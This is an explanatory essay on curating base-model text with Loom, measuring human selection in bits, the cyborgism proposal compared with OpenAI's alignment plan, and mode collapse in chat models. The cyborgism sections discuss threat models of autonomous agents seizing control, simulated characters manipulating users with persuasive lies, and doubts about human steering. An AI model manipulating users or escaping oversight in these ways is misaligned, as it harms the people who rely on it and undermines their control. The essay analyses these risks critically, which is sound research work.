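Loom's branches are different pieces of text, and five of them may express the same opinion in different words. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at MIT in which the branches are different assumptions. The idea comes from statistics, where analysts sometimes run the same data through every defensible combination of choices to see how much the conclusion depends on those choices.

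A user who asks whether we should fear death first chooses how to approach the question. One approach is to ask whether death deprives a person of something valuable, and another is to start from the experience of facing mortality. Each leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can also start from an answer and trace it back to the choices behind it, or compare two answers to find where their paths split.

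Three agents running on Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.6 build the tree in advance. The first writes it, the second checks it, and the third repairs what fails. The checks include whether each option fully describes the reasoning step it stands for and whether a plausible option is missing. A philosophy tree averages 60 decisions and 140 answers. Ye and colleagues tuned the system with one expert in each of three fields (philosophy, poetry and AI alignment), and the checks then agreed with the expert on 91% of new test cases. But the same model writes the options and looks for gaps in them, so the checker can easily miss an option that the writer left out.

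Ye and colleagues tested the system on 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then explored a conceptual multiverse for up to 20 minutes and revised the essay. One student reversed their answer, and another restructured the essay around different readings of the question. Two changed a definition or conclusion, and the last only added open questions.

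Members of the alignment group wrote down how an AI assistant should respond to a contested request, such as polishing an essay that calls European colonization a blessing for indigenous people. They did this once after ranking four sample answers and again after marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. The second time, two members changed their ideal answer, two kept a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one added three factors to consider.

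These revisions show that the students had more to say after using the tree, but not that the tree was better than the alternative. Everyone used the tree second, after writing a draft, and the alignment students spent about 35 minutes on it, compared with about ten on the ranking. Another session with ChatGPT, or more time to think, might have produced revisions too. Ye and colleagues also relied on the students' own remarks about how substantial the changes were, and did not have outside judges grade the essays.

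The interviews are more informative about how the structure affects people. One student, who had found ChatGPT "very shallow", said the tree showed that people were interpreting the question in fundamentally different ways. Another found the tree overwhelming. A third preferred ChatGPT for following a single line of thought and worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but still judged the system very helpful overall. A large Loom tree can cause the same problems, but users can rewrite any node, including the question at the root.

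## How much of the text comes from the human's choices?

A finished Loom text doesn't show the completions its author rejected, so it is poor evidence of how well the model writes. Suppose each paragraph a model writes has a 1% chance of being good. Someone who generates 100 paragraphs has a 63% chance of getting at least one that is good, and someone who generates 300 has a 95% chance. The paragraph they publish may look just like one from a model that succeeds half the time.

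People have argued about such cherry-picking since GPT-2. OpenAI presented that model in 2019 with a story about unicorns that it had picked from a set of samples, and called this "meta-cherry-picking". Köbis and Mossink (2020) recount in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* that when *The Economist* interviewed GPT-2, a critic objected that the magazine had printed only the most coherent and funny replies. Arram Sabeti was more open about a GPT-3 dialogue between the podcaster Tim Ferriss and Marcus Aurelius, which appears alongside *The Generative Age*. He told readers that he had picked the best responses and that GPT-3 had written everything except the prompts. Readers can't tell from that description whether he kept one response in two or one in fifty.

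Another GPT-3 user published an interview with a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, and confirmed in the comments that the answers were often the best of several. One reader felt misled, because the selection had hidden GPT-3's tendency to lose coherence in long texts. Another already assumed that any published GPT-3 text was cherry-picked. The user then posted five unselected answers to each of two prompts. The answers to the first were mostly brief pleasantries, and the answers to the second ranged from "Yes" to a long speech about a grand unified theory of rationality that was correct and useless.

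### Counting choices in bits

janus's post *Quantifying curation* measures this kind of selection in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four options is worth two bits and a choice among eight is worth three, so choosing one of *N* completions carries at most log₂ *N* bits. For five completions that is 2.3 bits. Successive choices add up, so 20 choices among five carry at most

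$$20 \times \log_2 5 \approx 46 \text{ bits}$$

There are about 95 trillion ways to make those 20 choices, and 46 bits is what it takes to specify one of them.

The figure is a maximum because it assumes that nobody could have predicted any of the choices. A passive user who accepts the first completion nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks evenly among the other four, contributes much less, about 0.7 bits per choice or 13 bits over the whole text.

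*N* also has to include everything the user could have kept. A user who rejects two sets of five completions and picks one from a third set has chosen one out of 15, which supplies at most 3.9 bits of information. Trying several prompts and publishing the best result also increases *N*, as does cutting a completion short. A user who can stop any of five 50-word completions after any word has up to 250 passages to choose from, or about 8 bits.

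A user who types isn't limited to what the model has sampled. If the model gave a word the probability *p*, typing that word adds −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of 1/1000 adds about 10 bits, as much as choosing one of 1,000 equally likely completions. A word with a probability of 0.99 adds almost nothing, since the model would nearly always have written it.

Choosing between the two branches of the fork in *First Cloth* adds at most one bit, while typing the first word of a branch would have added 2.7 bits for "working" or 5.5 for "as". Typing one surprising phrase can add more bits than a long session of selecting. Five typed words with probabilities of 1/1000 each add about 50 bits, slightly more than 20 choices among five options. These figures depend on the model, and a model that predicts a particular writer well will assign fewer bits to that writer's words.

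Even 46 bits is small compared with the information in the text itself. Suppose each of the 20 chosen completions is 50 tokens long and the model's sampling contributes an average of three bits per token (an invented but reasonable figure). The text then contains about 3,000 bits, and the user's choices account for at most about 1.5% of them. This percentage understates the user's influence on what the text is about, because many of the other bits decide only between synonyms or between equally good ways to start a sentence.

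### How far selection moves the output

Counting a person's choices doesn't show how much the chosen text differs from what the model would have produced on its own. Someone who picks one of eight completions without reading them has made a three-bit choice, but the result is no different from a single random sample.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model produces a text *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is the result after selection, the divergence in bits is

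$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero for the blindfolded user, because *q* and *p* are the same.

Now suppose the user always picks the completion they like best, a procedure known as best-of-*N*. Rank all the completions the model could produce from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), in such a way that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between them. The best of *N* samples ranks below some value *u* only if all *N* samples do, which has probability *u*ᴺ. The probability density of the best sample's rank is the derivative of this, *Nu*ᴺ⁻¹, while the density for a single sample is 1 everywhere. The divergence is therefore

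$$D = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For eight completions, it is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.2 nats (about 1.7 bits). The same density gives an average rank of *N*/(*N* + 1), so the best of eight is on average at the 89th percentile.

| Completions | Most a choice can carry (bits) | Shift from picking the best (bits) | Average percentile of the best |
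|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 67th |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 83rd |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 89th |
| 20 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 95th |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 99th |

The shift is always smaller than the choice, because the best completion might have come up without any selection. With two completions, for example, a single sample would have been the better of the two half the time. The table also shows that returns diminish quickly. Going from 20 completions to 100 means reading five times as much to raise the average pick from the 95th percentile to the 99th.

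These formulas assume that the samples are independent and that the user ranks them consistently, without ties, and always takes the top one. Real users get tired and change their minds, so their selection is probably weaker. The percentile is also relative to the model and to the user's taste, so a poem at the 89th percentile is still bad if nearly all of the model's poems are bad.

Many people instead read samples until one is good enough. If a fraction *a* of samples passes, this shifts the output by log₂(1/*a*) bits. Gwern Branwen estimated that he kept one GPT-2 poem in every 50 to 100 he read, which is 5.6 to 6.6 bits of selection, and one GPT-3 poem in five, which is 2.3 bits. If his standards stayed the same, he needed three to four fewer bits of selection per poem with GPT-3.

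A commenter on the Yudkowsky interview proposed using the divergence to judge how impressive a published GPT-3 text is. The user divides the possible continuations into two equally likely halves, then either chooses a half, which counts as one bit, or flips a coin, which counts as zero. Choosing among four options, such as three new paragraphs and a return to the previous position, would count as two bits. A text that required few bits would then be better evidence of the model's ability than an equally good text that required many.

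### Why selecting in small steps is so powerful

Shifts add up over successive steps just as choices do. If a user picks the best of five completions 20 times in a row, the total shift is about 23 bits, and the user has read 100 short completions, the equivalent of five full-length texts. To get the same shift by picking the best of many finished texts, the user would have to generate about 29 million.

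*Over the years, you have trained yourself to understand the human language*, an article on AI Dungeon 2, contrasts two ways of selecting text. Its authors steered their game by rewriting it line by line, while OpenAI chose its unicorn story from a set of samples. Both can be called cherry-picking, but working line by line gives a person far more control for the same amount of reading.

Two ways of selecting text can shift it equally but produce results of different quality. Someone who picks among finished stories can judge the endings, but someone picking paragraphs has to guess, and the best next paragraph may lead to a dull ending. Loom users can partly make up for this by going back to an earlier branch point.

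### What the bits leave out

Bits measure how much a person selected, not how well. A user who always picked the worst of eight completions would shift the output by 1.7 bits, the same as one who always picked the best, but down to the 11th percentile. Typing random letters would add more bits than typing a good sentence, because the model would assign the letters a much lower probability.

They also don't measure how much a choice matters. In the invented lab notebook, choosing between the two objections contributed at most one bit, the same maximum as choosing between two synonyms, but it turned a flawed test into a workable experiment.

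Near-identical options are a more practical problem because they leave the user less to choose from. If three of five completions propose the same experiment in different words and the other two each propose a different one, the user is choosing among three ideas, and that choice carries at most 1.6 bits. If all five propose the same experiment, the choice of idea carries none. Post-training tends to narrow a model's range of outputs, so five completions from a chat model may offer less choice than five from a base model.

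Kreminski (2025) illustrates the problem using image generation. An image generator given only the phrase "cat pirate" produced four pictures that reflected little except its stereotypes of a cat and a pirate. Picking one of the four would formally count as two bits of information, but the person would still have contributed little more than the idea of a cat who is a pirate. More detailed prompts produced pictures with more specific content. Similarly, a carefully written opening to a text can easily contribute more than the choices that follow it.

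### Does selection help AI poems pass as human?

Köbis and Mossink tested how human selection of a model's poems affects readers' judgments. In their first study, 30 people recruited online wrote short poems from two given opening lines. The researchers gave the same lines to a mid-sized GPT-2 that they had trained further on the work of professional poets, and chose which of its poems to use. Judges saw the poems in pairs, one by a person and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for correctly identifying which was which. They were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

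This comparison favored GPT-2 in two ways. The human poems were written on the spot by amateurs, and the researchers had screened GPT-2's output. So in the second study they used poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and gave the first two lines of each to the largest GPT-2 model. Each judge saw ten pairs, each made up of a human poem and a GPT-2 version. Some judges saw the versions that the two researchers agreed were best, while others saw versions drawn at random from the same set. One group of 185 people tried to identify the human poems, and a separate group of 384 picked the poems they preferred.

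| Average out of ten pairs | GPT-2 poem drawn at random | GPT-2 poem chosen by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge identified the origin correctly | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Judge preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

Guessing would give a score of five in the first row. Selection cut the judges' advantage over guessing by about three quarters, from 1.55 to 0.37. It affected their preferences much less, reducing the human poems' lead over an even split by about a quarter, from 1.69 to 1.23. The researchers may have mostly removed poems with obvious breakdowns, leaving poems that could pass as human without being especially good.

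This is good evidence that selection matters, since both versions of the test used the same model and the same human poems. The evidence that readers can't detect selected poems at all is weaker. The 96 judges who saw them did slightly better than chance, and a Bayesian analysis favored guessing over real ability by a factor of only 1.8. The experiment also used just ten pairs and one team of selectors. Its result depends on how many versions the selectors chose from, because the best of three falls on average at the 75th percentile and the best of fifty at the 98th.

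GPT-2 is also a very old model. If a model's typical poem is already believable, selection does less to help its poems pass as human. Branwen's falling discard rates are consistent with this, although he was looking for poems worth publishing, a higher standard than passing as human.

Köbis and Mossink also told half of the judges in the preference task which poem in each pair a human had written. In the second study, these judges preferred the human poem 6.44 times out of ten and the others preferred it 6.54 times, which was not a significant difference. The experiment did not test whether readers would care that someone had first discarded many worse poems.

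### Who wrote a curated text?

janus gave the model only a heading and the symbol that opens a block quotation to start *language ex machina*, and wrote almost none of its words. In the comments, janus nevertheless claims that the content is "very much due to me" and that most of the ideas are janus's own, or too similar to be an accident. If so, they got into the essay mainly through selection.

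This is plausible because a few hundred choices among several completions carry hundreds of bits of information, and a user with a goal in mind can use most of them to steer the ideas instead of the wording. But a user can only select ideas that the model produces, so the model must have been able to express these without being told them. The text's resemblance to janus's own thinking is weak evidence about where the ideas came from, because anyone who keeps the passages they find insightful will end up with a text that resembles their own views. Selection can lead to self-deception in the same way.

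Readers disagreed about whether the result was good. Several told janus that it was among the most profound things they had read. One commenter thought the art came mainly from the human, because a person had judged every passage and chosen which to continue. Another pointed to an invented Richard Feynman quotation and dead links, and argued that selection is useless when the samples contain nothing worth finding. janus had warned at the start that not everything in the essay was true. Counting bits would not settle this disagreement, because the count doesn't depend on whether the essay is profound or nonsense.

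*I Am Code* (2023), a book of poems generated by code-davinci-002, raises the same question about human editors. Choosing one poem in ten is 3.3 bits of selection per poem, and choosing one in a hundred is 6.6. For a book of fifty poems, that comes to 166 or 332 bits. Ordering the fifty poems can add another 214 bits, although few readers would say that their order matters more than which poems were chosen.

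A curated text would be much better evidence about the model if the author published how many completions they generated. Readers would also need to know which words the author typed, how many prompts they tried, and whether they selected paragraph by paragraph or only at the end. Loom saves most of this in its tree unless the user deletes branches, so a Loom user could publish the tree with the finished text.

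## What does cyborgism propose, and is the human really steering?

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus expect autonomous AI agents to take control of the future away from humanity, possibly by killing everyone, unless people coordinate to prevent it. They mostly leave delaying this to others. They aim to get as much alignment research as possible out of language models in the time that remains, without shortening that time. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a team of alignment researchers, coined the word "cyborgism", and others there helped develop the ideas.

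### Why not build an automated researcher?

Kees and janus compare building an AI research assistant to building the first cars, when builders took a carriage and replaced the horse with an engine. Such an assistant would take over some of a researcher's tasks, which is the obvious way to use AI in research. They think a base model makes a poor assistant because it lacks four things the job requires. It has no goals, so its text drifts wherever the likely continuations lead. It can't sustain a long argument, partly because each mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely. It lacks information about its situation, such as today's date, unless the prompt contains it. It is also unreliable, because its output varies enormously from one sample to the next.

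Developers could train a model until it had all four, but Kees and janus fear exactly this kind of AI system, one that reliably pursues a goal over a long period with accurate knowledge of its circumstances. They therefore think every improvement to the assistant also brings a dangerous agent closer. A model without these abilities is only good for narrow tasks, so by the time an assistant could transform alignment research, somebody would be close to building an agent that could take over.

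More limited designs don't avoid the problem. A genie needs the same skills as an agent to carry out orders. An oracle only answers questions, but it still has to split a hard question into parts, keep track of them and consult current facts. Kees and janus leave open whether an oracle would itself be safe, but they object to the research needed to build one.

A person already has all four abilities, so Kees and janus propose leaving the base model as it is and having a person supply the goals, long-term memory, knowledge of the situation and quality control. This reverses the usual roles, since the researcher becomes the assistant and keeps a brilliant but erratic model on task.

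The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from a capable assistant to a dangerous agent. A program that spends an hour looking for errors in a proof needs a little of all four abilities, but it is not obvious that improving it brings a takeover much closer. The argument also covers only what alignment researchers contribute. If companies train agents anyway because customers want them, researchers who refuse to help gain less time than the argument implies.

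### OpenAI's plan

Kees and janus were partly answering OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). In it, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu describe training models on people's ratings to follow instructions, training other models to help people judge work that is hard to check, and eventually training models to do alignment research. They aim to have models do nearly all the mental work that the research requires.

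Nobody knows a solution to alignment that will keep working however capable AI becomes, and OpenAI expected finding one to be very difficult, so it aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would increasingly review the system's work. That only helps if reviewing the research is much easier than producing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike gave the relative ease of reviewing as a reason for optimism. OpenAI had some early evidence that AI could help with reviewing. People found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when they were given the model's own criticisms of them. But a reader can check a summary against the original text, and a new argument about alignment has no such text to check against.

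OpenAI's plan covered the danger of agents. OpenAI noted that language models don't pursue goals of their own before further training, and that a research system would not need unrestricted internet access. It expected a system with human-level skill in only the relevant fields to be easier to align than a general or far more capable one. It also admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike conceded that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment.

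The two sides agreed about many of the risks but disagreed about whether anyone could align the assistant well enough before relying on it. One commenter on *Cyborgism* preferred its approach, arguing that building an AI to solve alignment hides the hard part of the problem inside the AI, while cyborgism treats the model more like a calculator and leaves the hard part to people.

### How the flaws become strengths

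Kees and janus argue that each of the four flaws is useful to someone who doesn't need the model to work alone.

A model without goals is easy to redirect. A small edit can send a base model's text somewhere completely different, and the model will continue any line of thought, whereas an agent tends to return to what it prefers. This flexibility also let janus's early historical simulations slide into science fiction, so it is a strength only when someone is choosing among the results.

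A model that retains nothing between prompts can look at a problem afresh. Researchers who have spent a month on an idea can't forget it at will, but they can delete their notes from the prompt and see how the model approaches the question without them. They can also save a prompt that worked and reuse it, which nobody can do with a productive state of mind. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a small fraction of what a recent base model like Olmo 3 can handle. The higher limit makes it easier to include a long argument, and the user can still clear the prompt.

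A model with no fixed place in the world can take on many roles and accept any assumption. In early 2023, Kees and janus found ChatGPT reluctant to reason about unlikely hypotheticals. janus used base models to criticize alignment ideas in imaginary conversations with researchers and to generate comment sections for unpublished drafts.

High variance matters because a researcher can throw bad output away. A company with millions of customers has to worry about its model's worst answers, while someone using Loom mostly cares about the best. Suppose one model's completions score 6 out of 10 on average and another's only 5, but the second model's scores vary twice as much. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best completions will on average score as follows:

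| Completions read | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The erratic model does better once the user reads four completions. The scores are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any bell curve. The table's figures apply only if the user always recognizes the best completion. If the user's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, selection brings half the benefit, and the erratic model needs nearly 30 completions to catch up.

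Cyborgism therefore relies on much the same assumption as OpenAI's plan, that people can recognize good research more easily than they can produce it. This assumption seems safer when the reader judges one paragraph at a time, having set the question and followed the argument so far, than when they judge a finished piece of research. But the reader can also miss a plausible mistake early in a Loom session. The comparison also assumes that post-training makes a model steadier and less varied, which is an empirical question.

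### Better tools and better-trained users

Kees and janus want more tools like Loom, which give a person finer control over a base model without changing it. They also want to train alignment researchers to use these tools until they can predict roughly how the model will continue a text. They compare prompting to rolling a ball across uneven ground, where its path becomes harder to predict the further it rolls. An experienced user knows the ground better and can stop the ball more often.

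Some of the proposed tools would show users what happens inside the model. Software can estimate what the model would predict at each layer, so a tool could show how early the model reached its final prediction, which may indicate how easy the prediction was. It could also show whether the model was drawing on the beginning of a document or only on the last few sentences. The second case would be a warning that the argument was about to become incoherent.

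The long-term vision is much more speculative. Kees and janus suggest that most of the human brain is a predictive model learned from experience, and that an external model could extend it as a "neocortex prosthesis". People already imagine what a friend would say, or imagine that a plan has failed so they can see why it might. Base models could do more of this for them, first through better software, then through training on each user's own data, and perhaps eventually through brain recordings. Kees admits to having no background in neuroscience and calls the resemblance between the brain and GPT the most tenuous of these claims.

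Bereska and Gavves also see an AI system as part of the user's extended self, but ask whether post-trained systems like ChatGPT might be a first step towards this. Kees and janus see a chat model as adding another set of preferences between the person and the predictor. Training a model to fit its user closely would blur the distinction between person and predictor, because it would also change what the model tends to produce.

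### Does only the human steer?

Kees and janus want the human to be "the only one steering", which is stricter than having a person approve actions or correct mistakes, as many AI systems do. They picture thinking as a long path of many small moves. Most moves follow from habit or association, but preferences steer the path by nudging many of them in the same direction. In a cyborg, as they use the word, all of these nudges should come from the person.

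A user can steer the text even when the model writes nearly all the words, because small pushes can add up to a large effect if they are consistent. Suppose each new paragraph makes an essay either one point more hopeful or one point gloomier, and the model produces both kinds equally often. After 100 paragraphs the changes mostly cancel out, and the essay typically ends about 10 points from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of paragraphs. If the user's choices shift the average by 0.3 points per paragraph, the essay moves about 30 points in the direction the user wants.

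The same arithmetic applies to any consistent tendency in the model. If the model makes each paragraph 0.1 points gloomier, that takes 10 points off the user's 30. Base models do have such tendencies. One commenter on *Cyborgism* gave the example of a model writing "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when nobody has asked it to play a role. Kees and janus had described correcting such output mainly as a way for OpenAI to avoid bad headlines. The commenter replied that the sentence shows a flaw in the model's picture of the world, and that a researcher should want to repair it. A user can reject a biased completion, but if every completion shares the bias, the user has to notice it and type something else.

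Another commenter agreed that cyborgism could increase human control for at least a decade, but thought the claim about steering was not unconditionally true, because the model also shapes the path at every step. janus's own account supports this. When a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would often answer that GPT had already proposed it days or months earlier. janus still decided which ideas to pursue, but the model had supplied most of the options.

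The most basic objection in the comments was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who is part of a cyborg still controls it. A researcher might start out investigating reward models, read an absorbing completion about something else, and spend the next month on that. The researcher would have made every choice, but the new goal would have come from the text. The commenter thought that the person might be in control, the machine might be, or control might lie somewhere in between, and only the first seemed safe. Another commenter replied that the real danger was that the combination could develop goals that belonged to neither the person nor the machine.

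Defenders of the proposal agreed that the question needed an answer, but asked why the problem was worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a person in the loop. That is a fair point, since someone who approves an agent's plans all day may also pick up the agent's priorities. But cyborgism deliberately makes the boundary between human and model harder to see. A user called Flipnash described a state with no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and janus replied that they had designed interfaces to produce that state. Kees and janus say a formal account of agency still has to be worked out. Until then, the claim that the human is steering rests on the researchers' own judgment.

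It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a base model's habits influence the text but don't work against the user's corrections. Nothing in the model's training rewards it for undoing those corrections, whereas an agent with a goal would try another way to reach it. Users can partly test this by editing a text away from a theme and seeing whether later completions return to it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that post-trained models are surprisingly resistant to such changes. Base models have recurring themes too, but small edits are more likely to send them in a new direction, so the difference is one of degree.

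### Agents inside the simulator

A model without post-training can still produce agents in its text, because a simulacrum can behave like an agent, as Bereska and Gavves point out. Cyborgism is designed to avoid agents that developers create through training, but it offers much less protection against agents that appear in the text.

Kees and janus stress that a base model doesn't make a less accurate prediction now to influence where the text goes later, though it may use some of its computation to anticipate later words. The text can still manipulate the user. If a story contains a skilled liar, the most accurate prediction of the liar's next sentence is a persuasive lie. That lie can affect the user much as a real liar's words would, even if the network has no goal of its own.

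Bereska and Gavves give the example of a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that a chatbot was sentient and to feel moral concern for it. They take this as a sign that simulacra could escape confinement by winning people over. "Escape" seems a stretch, since the chatbot's words changed one person's beliefs and actions. But words are also the only way a simulacrum could influence someone using Loom. janus thought that seeing several completions at once offers some protection, because it shows how arbitrary each one is.

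In 2023 these simulated agents were not very capable. *The Compleat Cybornaut* observes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could produce statements that sounded like plans but tended not to follow up on them over a long interaction. This is reassuring only while models have poor long-term coherence, one of the four flaws. A better predictor would also be better at writing a character who remembers its plans, so a stronger base model can be more dangerous even without post-training. The guide suggests software that would check a researcher's instructions for risky tasks before sending them to a model, including tasks that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. Such a filter would catch a user who asked for an agent, but it could easily miss an agent that the model started simulating, without being asked, in the middle of a story.

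### The human is the slow step

Even if the person does stay in control, the work may go too slowly to matter. Several commenters on *Cyborgism* raised this using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a model makes a share *p* of the work instantaneous and a person does the rest at the usual speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

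$$S = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours and a model does half of the work instantly. The other 20 hours remain, so the project is at most twice as fast. If the model could do 90% of the work instantly, 4 hours would remain and the project would be ten times as fast.

This is too generous to Loom, because users have to read completions and check their claims. If this checking takes a quarter of the time that the delegated work used to take, the speedup is much smaller:

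| Share the model takes over | Speedup without checking | Speedup with checking |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| All of it | No limit | 4.0 |

The commenter who pressed the objection hardest would have been very surprised if cyborgism made research even 50% faster. A smaller speedup would mean that, without any checking, a model saves less than a third of a researcher's time. On this view, agents will outcompete cyborgs because they don't have to wait for a person. *The Compleat Cybornaut* concedes that the human can become a bottleneck and that cyborgism may carry a high "alignment tax", meaning researchers give up a lot of productivity for safety.

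The law also limits OpenAI's plan as long as people review the AI systems' output. Agents avoid this limit completely only if nobody checks their work or other AI systems check it. One commenter considered the delay an advantage because a system that has to wait for a person can't improve itself explosively.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same and only gets faster. Kees and janus agree that speeding up existing tasks would bring limited gains. They hope that people working with simulators will learn kinds of thinking that neither could do before, so comparing the time taken with the old working time would make little sense. That would answer the objection, but in 2023 it was only a hope.

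Another reply in the comments granted that fully autonomous AI would eventually overtake human-steered work, but argued that nobody knows how far such work can go before then, so people should build tools to take it as far as possible. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post from the ACS research group, develops this idea. It divides the history of any field into a period when people clearly outperform AI, a "cyborg period" when teams of people and AI outperform either alone, and a period when the human contribution is negligible or harmful. In February 2023 the group placed programming in the cyborg period and alignment research still in the first.

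Chess shows how a cyborg period might end. A player can make the team weaker than the engine alone by overruling it, because someone whose advice is worse than the engine's in 99.9% of cases may be unable to tell which cases are the exceptions. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* disagreed, arguing that a player with an engine can never be worse than the engine, since the player can always accept its move. The human also stops being worth paying for if a team with a fixed budget would do better by spending the human's share on more computing power.

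The group still thinks that a short cyborg period could be decisive. People working with AI would have more power than people alone, know more about what advanced AI is like, and probably make the key decisions about deploying it. This is a good reason to prepare, but it only supports cyborgism if the period lasts long enough for researchers to learn and use the method. It also doesn't show that base models are the best models to work with, since people can work with chat models or agents too.

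### Three ways the plan could fail

Kees and janus name three ways their plan could fail to help alignment more than capabilities. The simplest is that it doesn't speed up alignment research enough to matter. They admit that most of their evidence is anecdotal, and that developers who lose touch with their users could waste years on tools nobody needs. They are most worried that tools built for alignment researchers will also help capabilities researchers, and would restrict access or end the project if that risk became too great.

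The plan could also improve AI capabilities directly, because the easiest way to make a tool more useful is often to make it more like an agent. Kees and janus illustrate this with a missile. Its designers can improve its shape and aim it more carefully, but they can't predict the wind, so at some point the best improvement is a computer that steers the missile towards the target. A language-model tool could also become more like an agent, one convenient feature at a time. For example, software that ranks completions for a tired user already makes some of the choices about where the text goes.

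Kees and janus expect people to be strongly tempted to record how humans steer and then automate it. Loom makes this especially easy because its tree stores, at every branch point, the completion the user continued alongside those the user rejected. Developers use the same kind of better-and-worse pairs in direct preference optimization, so a researcher who spends a year steering a base model by hand also produces a training set for a model that needs less steering. The plan for a neocortex prosthesis includes training models on such data, and Kees and janus warn in a footnote that, without care, this could turn into ordinary capabilities research.

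## Do base models produce more varied and original text than chat models?

Base models produce more varied text than the chat models built from them, often by a wide margin. There is less evidence that their text is more original, and readers often like it less. Variety matters to Loom users because reading five completions wastes time if they all have the same content.

### An early observation and its correction

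In 2022, OpenAI's API offered both davinci, the original base version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. janus had used base models for two years and found the newer model strangely repetitive. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) collected janus's examples and popularized "mode collapse" as a name for the problem. The term came from research on an older kind of generative model.

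When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there was no single answer and that each person had to decide. It often gave one token a probability above 99%, so the replies barely differed even at temperature 1. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much sharper peak at 97.

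The replies were also hard to steer. janus edited one partway through, adding that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The model continued sensibly from the edit, then finished with the same sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors and had not found them in davinci, even at low temperatures. In the most extreme case, which janus heard about from Paul Christiano, OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive text, and its stories always ended at a wedding party. Someone using Loom with such a model could keep editing a story without changing its ending.

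janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the original title said so. But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. It had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. janus had also compared it with the wrong base model, since OpenAI had probably built it on code-davinci-002, the model janus used for *language ex machina*. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the random numbers from that model were typically very similar to davinci's, so that comparison probably still holds.

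*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, and no longer found the peak at 97. It also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across four prompts, the entropy of the base model, davinci, was not consistently higher. davinci also reproduced one of janus's oddest examples, a story about a lawyer for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In six of its ten completions, the narrator left just as things got started. Those completions used a temperature of 0.3, though, which makes any model more repetitive.

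One commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure of variety, because a model might have many possible words at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003 far worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poetry, and complained that it kept rhyming even when explicitly told not to. Later researchers have mostly compared whole outputs, which better tests what a Loom user would notice.

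### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, avoided confusion over which base model to use by testing the base version of Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four post-trained versions of each. One of the four was Meta's own, and the other three came from the Tülu 3 recipe.

Each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. On a standard statistical measure, the chat models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers, or more, mainly because the chat models produced 7 too often. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency.

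The results were more mixed when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once. Three of the four larger chat models used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats, as people do when they try to be random. Only about one in 650 random sequences of this length has no repeats, but every chat model most often produced a sequence with none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random sequences do.

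Predictability has a cost in games, where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the likeliest one. They also had each model hide in one of seven places while the program searched the likeliest. These are the scores of the larger models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

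| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, preference tuning | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's chat model | −50 | −38 |

The smaller base model also beat all four of its chat versions in both games. No real opponent can read a player's probabilities, but the results show that the chat models had become predictable in games where that is a disadvantage. All four were also more predictable after winning or drawing a round of rock-paper-scissors than after losing one.

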